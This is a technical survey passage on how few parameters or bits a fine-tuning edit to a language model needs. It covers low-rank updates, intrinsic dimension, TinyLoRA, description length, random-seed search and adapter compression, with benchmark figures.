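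Ye and colleagues also took four finished RL-trained models and reduced the weight difference in each matrix to a single scaled-up direction. They then tested the models outside mathematics, on instruction following, safety and two kinds of general knowledge. Fifteen of the sixteen scores fell, by 2.6 to 7.2 points. The researchers take this to mean that the discarded directions preserve these abilities.

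However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already scored 78.3% before RL on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. It scored 77.4% with the full update and 73.2% with only the single stretched direction. Since the base model already had the ability, the stretched direction must have damaged it. Either the other directions offset this damage in the full update, or the stretching causes it.

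On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, RL raised the same model's score from 45.0% to 52.9%. The single direction raised it to 49.6%, a retained gain of 0.58. A rank of 1 was sufficient for the mathematics problems, but not for everything else that the update improved.

A fifth model was trained with both SFT and RL. Its single-direction version, however, scored 67.8% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 61.5% for the full update. Stretching one direction evidently doesn't break every model trained with SFT.

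The shape of the spectrum is poor evidence of whether the weaker directions are noise, and tests of behavior are more informative. Ye and colleagues also argue that these directions aren't noise because the singular values drop quickly at first and then decline in an almost straight line, but the singular values of a square matrix of pure noise follow nearly the same curve.

### The rank that training needs

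Another approach is to limit the rank of the weight difference before training and see whether the model still learns. LoRA does this, so comparing it with full fine-tuning gives evidence about the rank a behavior needs. Ye and colleagues cite work by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning in RL even at small ranks. They also trained a rank-1 LoRA themselves, and its update had almost no similarity to the strongest direction from full RL training, so if one direction is enough, it doesn't have to be that one.

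Biderman and colleagues found that SFT on programming problems needed a higher rank. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, LoRA scored 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, compared with 49.7% for full fine-tuning. When they trained on 20 billion tokens of raw code, LoRA scored 22.4% even at rank 256, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning. When they trained on mathematics problems, LoRA at rank 64 scored within two points of full fine-tuning.

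If training at low rank fails to produce a behavior, that doesn't prove the behavior needs a higher rank, because training may have missed a low-rank update that works. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA is very sensitive to the learning rate and to α, a setting that scales the update by α/r, where r is the rank. They also point out that reconstructing an update may take a higher rank than the task requires.

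In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) tested that possibility on edits they fully controlled. They trained a small model with 31 million parameters on artificial facts, each linking a subject to a value, and then fine-tuned it to change some of those facts. The model's matrices have a maximum rank of 256. They measured the rank needed to capture 95% of each full fine-tuning update, and separately looked for a LoRA rank high enough to make the same edit.

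For a single changed fact, the update from full fine-tuning had a rank below 40, and LoRA succeeded at rank 32. When Iofinova and Alistarh changed ten facts from the same old value to the same new one, the rank from full fine-tuning was much higher, but LoRA still succeeded at rank 32. Ten different changes needed a LoRA rank of 64. For these larger changes, restricting full fine-tuning to some of the model's layers still produced the edits and lowered the rank of the updates, in some cases by a factor of ten. For a single fact, the same restriction raised the rank by up to 27%. They conclude that the rank found in full fine-tuning is not a helpful guide to choosing a LoRA rank. The smallest LoRA rank they tried was 32, so the edits that succeeded at that rank may need an even lower one.

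A small edit doesn't have to be low-rank, either. In *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025) trained a small random subset of the weights, which doesn't limit the rank of the weight difference, and got results competitive with LoRA on text classification. They suggest that LoRA works because it reduces the model's capacity to change, and that low rank is only one way to do that. Their models also had a fully trainable final layer, which may explain part of the results.

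In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) report the widest gap in rank between similarly accurate updates. They trained RoBERTa-base, an older and much smaller language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning reached 87.5% accuracy with an effective rank above 400, and LoRA reached 86.8% at rank 1. The effective rank also depended on LoRA's scaling factor, α. At a LoRA rank of 768, the maximum for this model, it was above 100 with α = 1,536 but below 50 with α = 8.

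The two methods did differ in how much of the model's original language modeling ability was lost, but Shuttleworth and colleagues found that effective rank didn't explain the difference. They found a better explanation in what they call *intruder dimensions*, strong singular directions of the fine-tuned matrix that are nearly at right angles to every singular direction of the base matrix. LoRA often creates them at low ranks, and full fine-tuning almost never does. Among LoRA models trained with different learning rates, those with more intruder dimensions had forgotten more. On a task of recognizing duplicate questions, reducing the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 70% of its strength cut forgetting by a third and left accuracy unchanged.

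## How few trainable directions are enough?

Even a rank-1 update of a large model takes millions of numbers to specify. Intrinsic dimension is a much stricter count, because a single short list of coordinates has to adjust the whole network.

### Training in a random subspace

Li and colleagues introduced the measure for neural networks in 2018. They froze the starting weights, chose d random directions in the space of all D weights, and trained only how far to move along each direction. The weights are then

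θ = θ0 + Pz

where P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, one column per direction, and z is the list of d coordinates that training adjusts. With pretrained models, z starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. The experimenter repeats the run with larger and larger d until the model reaches 90% of the score it gets from full training. If full training gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. The smallest d that reaches the target is the estimated intrinsic dimension.

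For example, take a network with four weights and the single direction (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Setting z to 0.2 adds 0.1 to three weights and subtracts 0.1 from the other. Training can pick any value of z, but it can't change one weight without changing the other three.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the procedure to pretrained language models. One of their tasks was MRPC, in which the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. BERT-base, with 110 million weights, needed 1,861 coordinates. The larger RoBERTa-Large needed only 322. (Storing P for 1,000 directions in RoBERTa-Large would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so they used a fast random transform that never writes the matrix out.)

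They also tried a version that scales each layer separately:

θᵢ = θ0,ᵢ + λᵢ(Pz)ᵢ

Here i is the layer, and λᵢ is a trained number that scales the change to that layer. A model with m layers uses m of its d coordinates for these numbers. Training can then concentrate the update in the layers where it helps most. On MRPC, this lowered the number of coordinates needed to 1,608 for BERT-base and 207 for RoBERTa-Large. The RoBERTa-Large result is the source of the often-quoted figure of about 200.

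The number of directions needed depends heavily on the base model. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It kept falling as pretraining went on, although pretraining never used the data for those tasks. Across existing models, intrinsic dimension also tended to be lower in larger ones. A figure like 207 therefore depends on both the task, MRPC, and the model, RoBERTa-Large.

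### Counting constraints

A random subspace works for a geometric reason, which is easiest to see with three weights, a, b and c. Suppose all three are 1 in the base model, and the behavior appears whenever a + b + c = 6. The solutions form a plane, and a random line through the base model will almost certainly cross it, so one coordinate is enough. Now suppose the behavior also requires a − b = 2. The solutions then form a line, which a random line through the base model will almost never meet. With two coordinates, training can search a whole plane, which will almost certainly cross the line of solutions.

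In general, each constraint on the weights becomes one equation in the coordinates z, and solving k independent equations usually takes at least k unknowns. If the solutions form an s-dimensional set among D weights, there are D − s constraints, so a random d-dimensional subspace usually meets the set only when

d + s ≥ D

The smallest d that works is then D − s, the number of constraints the behavior imposes, however large D is. A network with a billion weights and 200 constraints would need 200 trainable coordinates, and its solutions would form a set with 999,999,800 dimensions. If the update must preserve things the base model already does right, those count as constraints too.

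This formula fails with a 90% threshold. A model that scores somewhat above the threshold will usually stay above it if all its weights change very slightly. The acceptable weights therefore form a region with some thickness in every direction, so s equals D and the formula gives an intrinsic dimension of zero. But a random line can still miss the region, and the chance of that depends on how thick the region is compared with its distance from the base model.

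A simple linear model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose there are k equally strict constraints, the base model misses them by a total distance L, and the threshold tolerates a miss of r. A random subspace with d < k coordinates can typically remove a share d/k of the squared error, so training succeeds once

d ≥ k(1 − r²/L²)

With 1,000 constraints, 750 coordinates are enough if the tolerance is half the original error, and 190 are enough if it is nine tenths. The measured dimension therefore depends on both the number of constraints and how loose they are, which the local learning coefficient handles more directly. The formula also suggests why pretraining lowers the number of coordinates needed, since a base model that starts closer to the solutions has a smaller L.

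Finite training causes the opposite error, because a solution in the subspace may be very far away. A random subspace with 1,861 of BERT-base's 110 million dimensions contains only about 0.4% of the length of any given direction, the square root of 1,861/110,000,000. To move one unit in a direction the behavior needs, the weights have to move about 240 units, almost all of it perpendicular to that direction. Training can succeed only if this extra movement barely affects the network. When training fails at some d, the subspace may contain no solution, or the optimizer may not have reached one that exists.

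### Ninety percent of what?

The usual threshold is 90% of the score from full fine-tuning, which can be much easier to reach than 90% of the gain from fine-tuning. On MRPC, always giving the more common answer scores 68.4%. Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, got 84.5% from full fine-tuning of BERT-base. The 90% threshold is then 76.0%, which is less than halfway from 68.4% to 84.5%.

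On some tasks, a model can reach 90% of the full fine-tuning score without any change to the main part of the network. With BERT's encoder (the layers between the word embeddings and the final classifier) completely frozen, the model scored 88.8% on a test of sentiment in movie reviews. Full fine-tuning scored 92.0%, so the 90% threshold was 82.8%. The frozen encoder also passed the threshold on QQP, a test of recognizing duplicate questions. By this rule, the encoder's intrinsic dimension is zero on both tasks.

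For QQP, Aghajanyan and colleagues had found that BERT-base needs 9,295 coordinates. Their count differs from Zhang, Liu and Shao's at least partly because their subspace included the new classifier, which starts out random. Zhang, Liu and Shao trained the layers outside the encoder in the ordinary way and did not count them.

### Better subspaces

A random subspace is a poor guess about where the useful directions are. Zhang, Liu and Shao took theirs from an earlier training run. They fine-tuned BERT on a task, saved its weights at 32 points along the way, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which each layer had moved. They then went back to the base model and trained it again, moving each layer only along those directions. (The largest task got 64 directions per layer instead of 32.)

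The model trained in the chosen subspace averaged 81.2% over eight tasks, compared with 82.1% for full fine-tuning and 69.8% with the encoder frozen. Training in a random subspace of the same size gave 72.5%. The chosen subspace therefore kept 93% of full fine-tuning's gain over the frozen encoder, while the random one kept 22%.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the random subspace, because the other subspace came from a run that had already learned the task. In the extreme case, the only direction could be the finished update Δθ. Setting z to 1 would then restore the fine-tuned model exactly, so every behavior would have an intrinsic dimension of at most 1. Intrinsic dimension is therefore meaningful only if the rule for choosing the subspace is fixed without using a solution already found by training.

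Subspaces from other tasks avoid most of this problem. When Zhang, Liu and Shao trained BERT in a seven-dimensional subspace built from the other seven tasks, it averaged 76.5%, compared with 70.8% in a random eight-dimensional subspace. So some directions are useful for many language tasks, and a random subspace mostly misses them.

### TinyLoRA

In February 2026, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which takes its subspace from the base model's own weights and needs no earlier run. For each matrix W, the update is

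ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

V contains the r strongest input directions of W, Σ contains their singular values, and U contains the matching output directions. In the main experiments r was 2. Multiplying an input by Vᵀ gives its components along the two input directions. The 2×2 matrix in the brackets mixes these two numbers, Σ scales them, and U turns them back into a full-size output. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains the small matrix directly, which takes four numbers per weight matrix. TinyLoRA builds it as a weighted sum of fixed random 2×2 matrices P₁ to Pᵤ and trains only the coefficients v₁ to vᵤ.

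Different weight matrices can also share the same trained numbers. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 attention and feed-forward matrices, so 13 trained numbers amount to about one for every 15 matrices. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) showed that every such sharing arrangement is a linear subspace of the LoRA-XS updates. TinyLoRA thus has the form θ0 + Pz, where P is partly random and partly copied from the structure of the base model.

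Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model scored 76% before training. With 13 trainable coordinates, RL raised this to 91% and SFT to 83%. With 120, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. Morris and colleagues report that the RL gain with 120 coordinates is 95% of the gain from full training. This implies that full training adds about 20 points and that RL with 13 coordinates retains about 75% of that gain.

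One proposed explanation is that the model has to store less information in RL than in SFT. However, the SFT runs used answers that the model had not written. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained TinyLoRA by on-policy distillation, which isn't RL but also trains on the model's own answers. On mathematics problems, this gave about 10% more reward than direct RL for the same number of steps. Tiny updates can therefore work without RL, and training on the model's own answers may be what matters. The result also means the measured dimension depends on the training method, even in a fixed family of subspaces.

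### The baseline problem

In another table by Morris and colleagues, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training, 91.8% after training 13 coordinates, and 91.7% after full fine-tuning. The intrinsic dimension under the 90% rule would again be zero, because the model already scores above the 82.5% threshold before training.

The models in this table trained on a harder set of problems, and the table averages six mathematics tests:

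| Trained coordinates | Average score | Share of the full score | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% | 73% | 0 |
| 13 | 50.1% | 91% | 0.66 |
| 196 | 53.2% | 96% | 0.87 |
| 392 | 54.4% | 99% | 0.95 |
| 7.6 billion (full) | 55.2% | 100% | 1 |

Thirteen coordinates are enough to reach 90% of the full score, but the smallest size in the table that keeps 90% of the gain is 392. Both thresholds sound reasonable, yet they give answers that differ by a factor of 30. The base model matters even more. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has the same number of weights as the first model, kept 70% of the gain with 392 coordinates and 80% with 100,352.

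The gains may also include differences in prompts or grading, because the scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from another group's paper. In their own test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any training, Kulkarni and colleagues found 91.7% on GSM8K and 75.4% on MATH-500, nearly the same as the 91.8% and 74.6% that Morris and colleagues report after training 13 coordinates. When Kulkarni and colleagues used RL to train up to 4 coordinates on problems that did not include GSM8K, the model's GSM8K score rose by at most 0.4 points.

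Part of the jump from 76% to 91% therefore probably came from something simpler than better mathematics, such as finishing answers or putting them in the expected form. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that mainly its style has to change, for example toward longer answers. This doubt affects the comparison between RL and SFT less, since both started from the same 76%.

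### Searching the same subspace without gradients

With only a few coordinates, one can search for good values without gradients. In October 2026, Kulkarni and colleagues did this with Bayesian optimization. Their program tries a setting of the coordinates and counts how many of 256 training problems the model solves. It then fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the coordinates and uses that fit to choose the next setting. They compared this method with ordinary RL in the same TinyLoRA subspaces on ten models.

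On Qwen2.5-7B, before instruction tuning, the gains on MATH-500 were:

| Coordinates | RL | Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 2 | 2.2 points | 7.1 points |
| 4 | 6.9 points | 10.3 points |

With two coordinates, RL found less than a third of the improvement that the subspaces were shown to contain, so an intrinsic dimension measured with RL alone would have been too high. Bayesian optimization did better than RL with two coordinates, but its advantage disappeared at 8, and it generally did worse than RL with 64 or 256.

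A LoRA with 81 million parameters gained 28.5 points on the same test, so the best four-coordinate result has a retained gain of only 0.36. Even that may overstate how much mathematics the model learned from training four coordinates. The scores above come from answers sampled from the model's probabilities, and the base model gets 43.5% that way. When it always picks the most probable next token, the base model gets 64.0%, and training four coordinates for that way of answering added only 2.4 points. Much of the gain in the sampled scores probably came from making unlikely, bad continuations rarer.

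Training two coordinates produced the largest gain, raising Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's GSM8K score by 27.3 points. The model had often got stuck repeating itself, and stopping the repetition, an even simpler change, accounts for part of the gain. It makes sense that correcting one fault that affects many answers can have a very low intrinsic dimension.

On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, RL with up to four coordinates changed accuracy by at most 1.9 points on the two main tests. A rank-32 LoRA raised their GSM8K scores by about 19 points, so these models could learn the task, but apparently not within TinyLoRA's tiny subspaces. Morris and colleagues also found a Llama model much harder to improve than Qwen, though the Llama model reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500 coordinates. They suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

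### What the count leaves out

Rebuilding an update takes the matrix P as well as the coordinates, but intrinsic dimension counts only the coordinates. Omitting P matters little for a purely random subspace, because a short program and one random seed reproduce the whole matrix. But the subspaces of Zhang, Liu and Shao come from earlier training, and storing them takes far more information. BERT-base has about 85 million encoder weights, so 32 directions for each layer come to about 2.7 billion learned numbers.

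Anyone with the base model can compute the U, Σ and V that TinyLoRA uses, and a seed gives its random matrices. These don't fully determine the update, because singular directions have no fixed sign. Flipping an input direction together with its output direction leaves W unchanged, but if only one of the two pairs in a matrix flips, the same coordinates produce a different ΔW. Kulkarni and colleagues found that different GPU models returned different signs for 7% to 15% of the directions they checked, so they stored the directions with each trained adapter instead of relying on another machine to recompute them. A fixed sign convention would solve most of this problem, but it would also be part of the description. Trying many seeds and reporting the best one also puts some information into the choice of seed. The number of bits in the 13 coordinates is a separate question.

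A few coordinates can also produce a large, widespread change. The product of U, Σ, the mixing matrix and Vᵀ generally has no zero entries, so changing a single coordinate shifts every weight in every matrix that shares it. With 13 coordinates, TinyLoRA can change all of the more than six billion attention and feed-forward weights in Qwen2.5-7B. Before rounding to BF16, each matrix's update still has a rank of at most 2. Rounding may hide many of the smaller shifts.

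## How short can the instructions for the behavior be?

TinyLoRA's 13 trained numbers take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each. Anyone with the base model and the fixed parts of the method can rebuild the fine-tuned model from them. More generally, a behavior's *description length* is the number of bits in the shortest message that lets someone who already has the base model produce the behavior. The message can be of any kind, such as trained weights, a few training examples, a prompt, or a seed for a random number generator.

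### Task complexity

In February 2026, Vergara-Browne and colleagues turned this idea into a formal definition. The *complexity* of a task T at level δ is the length of the shortest program with an expected score of at least δ:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

This program has to be self-contained. To solve 90% of grade-school mathematics problems, it would have to include everything needed to read English and plan a calculation, so it would presumably be very long. A second definition gives the program free access to the base model's weights θ0:

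C(T, δ | θ0) = min { length(P) : score(P using θ0) ≥ δ }

The information a model contains about a task is the length of the shortest program that performs the task without access to the model's weights, minus the length of the shortest program that performs it with access. This difference can't be negative, because a program can always ignore the weights. It also can't be much larger than the compressed size of the model, because a program without access could include a compressed copy of the model.

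No algorithm can compute these lengths for every task. A task may consist of printing one particular string, so such an algorithm would find the length of the shortest program for any string. If the algorithm took a few thousand bits to write down, adding a few lines would produce a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose shortest program is over a million bits long. But that program would itself be only a few thousand bits long, which is a contradiction.

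The length of a program that works is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues find such bounds only for programs with access to a model, because they have no good way to estimate the length without one. So they can't measure how much information a model contains about a task.

### Three kinds of program

Their first kind of program contains training data. It decompresses a batch of examples, trains the model on it, and moves on to the next batch. The compression uses the model itself, through a method called arithmetic coding, which stores a token in about −log2 p bits if the model gives it probability p. A token with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, and one that the model is almost certain of costs almost nothing. Examples that resemble what the model already expects are therefore cheap to send. (Vergara-Browne and colleagues calculated these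 sizes from the probabilities instead of writing the compressed files.)

The second kind contains the weights of a trained LoRA, usually at 16 bits per number. A rank-1 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns the rank and the number of bits per weight to use for each matrix.

The third kind contains a compressed prompt with a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. It leaves every weight unchanged, so it isn't a weight edit. But in principle, a short program could convert the prompt into a weight edit by having the model answer questions with the prompt, then fine-tuning it to give the same answers without the prompt. If the model can also write the questions, the conversion adds little more than the training code to the length of the instructions.

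Only the finished program counts toward the length. Training an adapter may take hundreds of thousands of examples, but the recipient needs only the adapter. One can also compress an update after training, as David and colleagues do.

### Length and performance

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, all from the end of the first stage of pretraining. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program about 275 times as long, at 151 kilobytes, raised it to 78.4%, a further 6.2 points. Programs much longer than that did not improve the score substantially.

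In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as "use only lowercase", all three models needed a little over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores.

Prompts generally gave the best results among the shortest programs, training data among medium-length ones, and adapter weights among the longest. The shortest kind of program therefore depends on the target score, and a behavior has a curve of lengths, one for each score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to pick a point on that curve below which a change would count as superficial.

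Some points on the curve are probably far above the minimum length. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is about the size of all its weights at 16 bits each, so the program probably contains the entire fine-tuned model. The compressed training set for this task takes only about 30 million bits. If the recipient could repeat the training exactly, a program containing the data and the training code would produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long.

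Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried to shorten the programs by combining two methods. They trained on a small set of examples, then learned how strongly each training step should count in each layer. This did not improve the curve. They couldn't tell whether the curve was already close to the minimum or the combination didn't work.

### The effect of post-training

The same measurements gave much shorter program lengths on finished models, which had been through the developers' own fine-tuning and RL. Before this post-training, Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million bits (3 megabytes) on IFEval. Afterwards, less than a kilobyte was enough for strong performance, and extending the program beyond 10,000 bits made almost no difference. The best scores also improved, with SmolLM3's rising from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K.

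A description length is always relative to a particular base model, and changing the base can reduce it by a factor of hundreds or more without making the behavior itself simpler. The developers had post-trained these models on 150 to 180 gigabytes of text, and whatever the models learned from it now belongs to the base model, so it isn't counted in the description length. That text included training material for both GSM8K and IFEval, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that this may explain part of the drop.

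### Free software

The recipient also needs software to run the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the Python script but not the libraries it uses, including the large ones that run language models. This is reasonable, since nobody could use the weights without such software. It also has some theoretical support. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the complexity of every task by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can simulate the other.

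But that fixed number can be far larger than the lengths being compared. A language-model library contains megabytes of code, and the shortest programs here are about 500 bytes. Someone could also put the entire solution into a library and reduce the program to one line. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out this loophole and say they did not use it. The most specialized library they used performs arithmetic coding with language models.

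The script accounts for a large part of the shortest lengths. A script that loads a prompt takes 3,704 bits. The 4,358-bit program for mathematics is probably of this type, judging by its length, which would leave only 654 bits, or 82 bytes, for the compressed prompt. The translation prompt would take 288 bits. Even the script that runs the base model with an empty prompt takes 2,952 bits, so most of the measured length of these short programs is unrelated to the behavior. In programs of a megabyte, the script is a negligible fraction of the length.

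### One seed out of 5,000

An edit can have an even shorter description if the recipient can generate it from a random seed. A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. In March 2026, Gan and Isola used this for a search method they call RandOpt. It generates 5,000 versions of a model by adding random noise to every weight:

θ = θ0 + σ·ε(s)

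Here ε(s) is the noise from seed s, and the noise scale σ is 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003. RandOpt tests each version on 200 training problems and keeps the best.

Anyone with the base model and the list of seeds can rebuild the chosen version from its position in the list. Specifying one of 5,000 positions takes log2 5,000, or about 12.3 bits. But the noise changes nearly every weight, and because it is independent from weight to weight, the update has full rank. The edit is therefore about as large as possible when measured by sparsity or numerical rank.

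The noise scale adds at most log2 3 bits, or about 1.6. It adds nothing if the position in the list already determines the scale, as in Gan and Isola's pseudocode.

RandOpt usually keeps the best 50 versions and takes a majority vote over their answers. The order of the 50 seeds doesn't matter, so specifying them takes about 400 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 50 from 5,000. Including a separate noise scale for each version would bring the total to about 480 bits, or 60 bytes.

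Gan and Isola also turned the fifty voting models into a single edit by training one model on the group's answers to 500 problems. On GSM8K, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 58.8% to 74.9%, compared with 76.4% for the vote, so the single model kept 91% of the vote's gain. The 3-billion-parameter version kept 62%. Describing the single model would require sending the seeds and, unless the recipient already had them, the 500 problems.

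### Solution density as a code length

The solution density δ(m), the share of random perturbations that raise the score by at least m, also gives a description length. (This δ is unrelated to the target level in task complexity.) Suppose the sender and the recipient have the same endless list of random perturbations. The sender tries them in order and sends the position of the first one that works. If a share δ of all perturbations work, that position will typically be around 1/δ, and a number of that size takes about

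−log2 δ bits

If one perturbation in a thousand works, the code length is about 10 bits, and each halving of that fraction adds one bit. A good code needs at most about 1.5 bits more than this on average.

In the Qwen2.5 family, Gan and Isola measured what share of 500 perturbed models did at least as well as the unperturbed one. As model size increased from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For Countdown, that shortens the code from 3.6 bits to 0.7.

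These figures use m = 0, so they include models that are no better than before. If noise pushed the score up or down at random, about half of the perturbed models would pass. The rise therefore shows mainly that noise harms larger models less. The growth in density for gains of at least 5 points is better evidence that useful edits become more common in larger models.

Random search can only find edits with short codes. An edit with a b-bit code takes about 2^b tries to find, so 5,000 tries can find edits with codes of up to about 12 bits. Most edits of 151 kilobytes would take far too many tries to find. Gröger and colleagues repeated the search with 300 perturbations, enough for codes of about 8 bits. They found improvements on GSM8K in 12 of 18 models, though on average only a fifth of the 20 best perturbations improved the score on new problems. They also tried nine behaviors, such as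 answering in a given style or applying a cipher. For the three behaviors that tolerated the least variation in a trained edit, no perturbation worked in any model.

A small test set may also fail to identify a good perturbation when one exists. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař compared ordinary random perturbations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with searches restricted to a few directions, giving both the same number of tries. On four batches of Countdown problems, the restricted searches won twice and lost twice. They did better when Lžičař used the test results themselves to choose which candidate to keep, which isn't possible in real use.

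### What the seeds change

Gan and Isola examined how the seeds improved Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K. With 50 versions voting, the model scored 86.7%. On 19.0% of the problems, the base model had already found the right answer but written it in a form that the strict checker rejected. On another 12.3%, the base model's answer was wrong and the vote corrected it. Format therefore accounts for about 60% of the newly accepted answers. A dozen bits could plausibly be enough to select a version that puts its answer in the right place.

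An even simpler example is a chemistry test that asks the model to sort reactions into ten classes. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reran RandOpt with the original code. The score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 6.3% to 31.9%, which is exactly the score for always naming the most common class. The instruction to always name one specific class out of ten takes 3.3 bits.

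Dufour and colleagues confirmed the large gains from voting, but found that the gains don't require changing the weights. They left the model frozen and created each voter by adding a fixed set of random offsets, one per token, to the model's next-token scores. They then selected the best voters in the same way as RandOpt. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

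For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, even selection was unnecessary:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer from the base model | 66.6% |
| Vote of 50 selected models with noisy weights | 91.7% |
| Vote of 50 selected sets of token preferences | 90.7% |
| Vote over ordinary random samples from the base model | 92.1% |

The last method needs no list of seeds, only an instruction to sample several answers and take the most common one. Gan and Isola had reported just 66.8% for such a vote on the same model and test, so their comparison made the seeds look more important than they were. Selecting seeds did help with weaker models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the vote over ordinary samples reached at most 34.3%, compared with 37.4% for the selected noisy models.

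Without voting, the choice of seed mattered little for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The best single seed gained 11 points on the problems used to select it, but only 2.4 on new ones. In a related comparison on new problems, the base model scored 67.7%, models with arbitrary seeds 69.4%, and models with selected seeds 69.7%. So the 12.3 bits may correctly describe the chosen edit, but most of the improvement on the selection problems was luck. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters.

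### Where the information is

A 12-bit message can distinguish only 4,096 possibilities. It can select a model that solves mathematics problems only if one of those possibilities is such a model, so most of the information is in the base model and the *decoder*, the shared software that turns the message into a working model. A short description length shows that the behavior is easy to specify from that starting point, but not that it uses little of the network when it runs.

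Gröger and colleagues found direct evidence of the base model's role by studying OLMo-2-7B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. At each checkpoint, they trained an edit of the same size, one added vector per layer. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, these vectors already raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science questions, models adapted before 105 billion tokens did no better than always giving the most common answer. Edits of the same size worked on later checkpoints because the base model had learned more.

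Instructions for a behavior that pretraining can't supply also have a minimum length. For example, a cipher that replaces each of the 26 letters according to a random key has 26! possible keys, or about 2^88. Fewer than 2^78 programs are shorter than 78 bits, and each can implement at most one key. So for any base model and decoder chosen before the key, fewer than one key in a thousand has a program that short. This count doesn't show which keys have short programs, but a typical key needs close to 88 bits or more.

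## How far can a trained update be compressed before the behavior is lost?

Seeds, prompts and tiny subspaces give edits that have short descriptions by design. Ordinary training doesn't limit an update's description length, but one can compress a finished update until the behavior disappears. The smallest version that still produces the behavior gives another upper bound on the behavior's description length.

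### The behavioral rate

In November 2026, David and colleagues did this with LoRA adapters. They trained each adapter once and compressed it to various sizes without retraining. They saved each version as a file, loaded the file back into the base model, and measured the model's prediction error on unseen examples. The *rate* of a version is its file size in bits, including everything needed for decoding, divided by how many numbers the original adapter contains. The *behavioral rate* is the smallest measured rate at which the retained gain, computed from this prediction error, is at least τ:

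R*(τ) = min { r : retained gain at rate r ≥ τ }

David and colleagues usually set τ to 0.9. Their standard adapter for Qwen2.5-7B has rank 16 and about 40 million parameters. It takes up 80 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 2.5 megabytes at 0.5 bits per parameter.

The result depends on the *codec*, the fixed procedure that turns an update into bits and back. At one bit per value and above, this codec keeps all of B and A but rounds each number to one of a few levels, such as four at two bits, which it sets separately for each row. At one bit, there is only a positive and a negative level, so each number keeps its sign but loses its individual size. To get below one bit, the codec deletes some of the adapter's 16 directions (a column of B and the matching row of A) and codes the rest at one bit. Deleting half of them gives a rate of 0.52 bits per value, slightly above half a bit because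 the file also stores the levels.

### Errors in the wrong places

An obvious way to improve a codec is to make the decoded weights as close as possible to the originals. David and colleagues tested this approach on Mistral-7B adapters that had raised GSM8K accuracy by 61.5 points. The weight error in the table is the length of the difference between the decoded and original weight vectors, divided by the length of the original vector.

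| Code | Bits per value | Weight error | Share of the accuracy gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 2 bits | 1.97 | 0.31 | 99% |
| Uniform, 1 bit | 1.02 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Adaptive, may delete rows | 0.98 | 0.54 | 3% |
| Adaptive, keeps every row | 1.03 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Coarse code that allows exact zeros | 0.63 | 0.88 | 61% |

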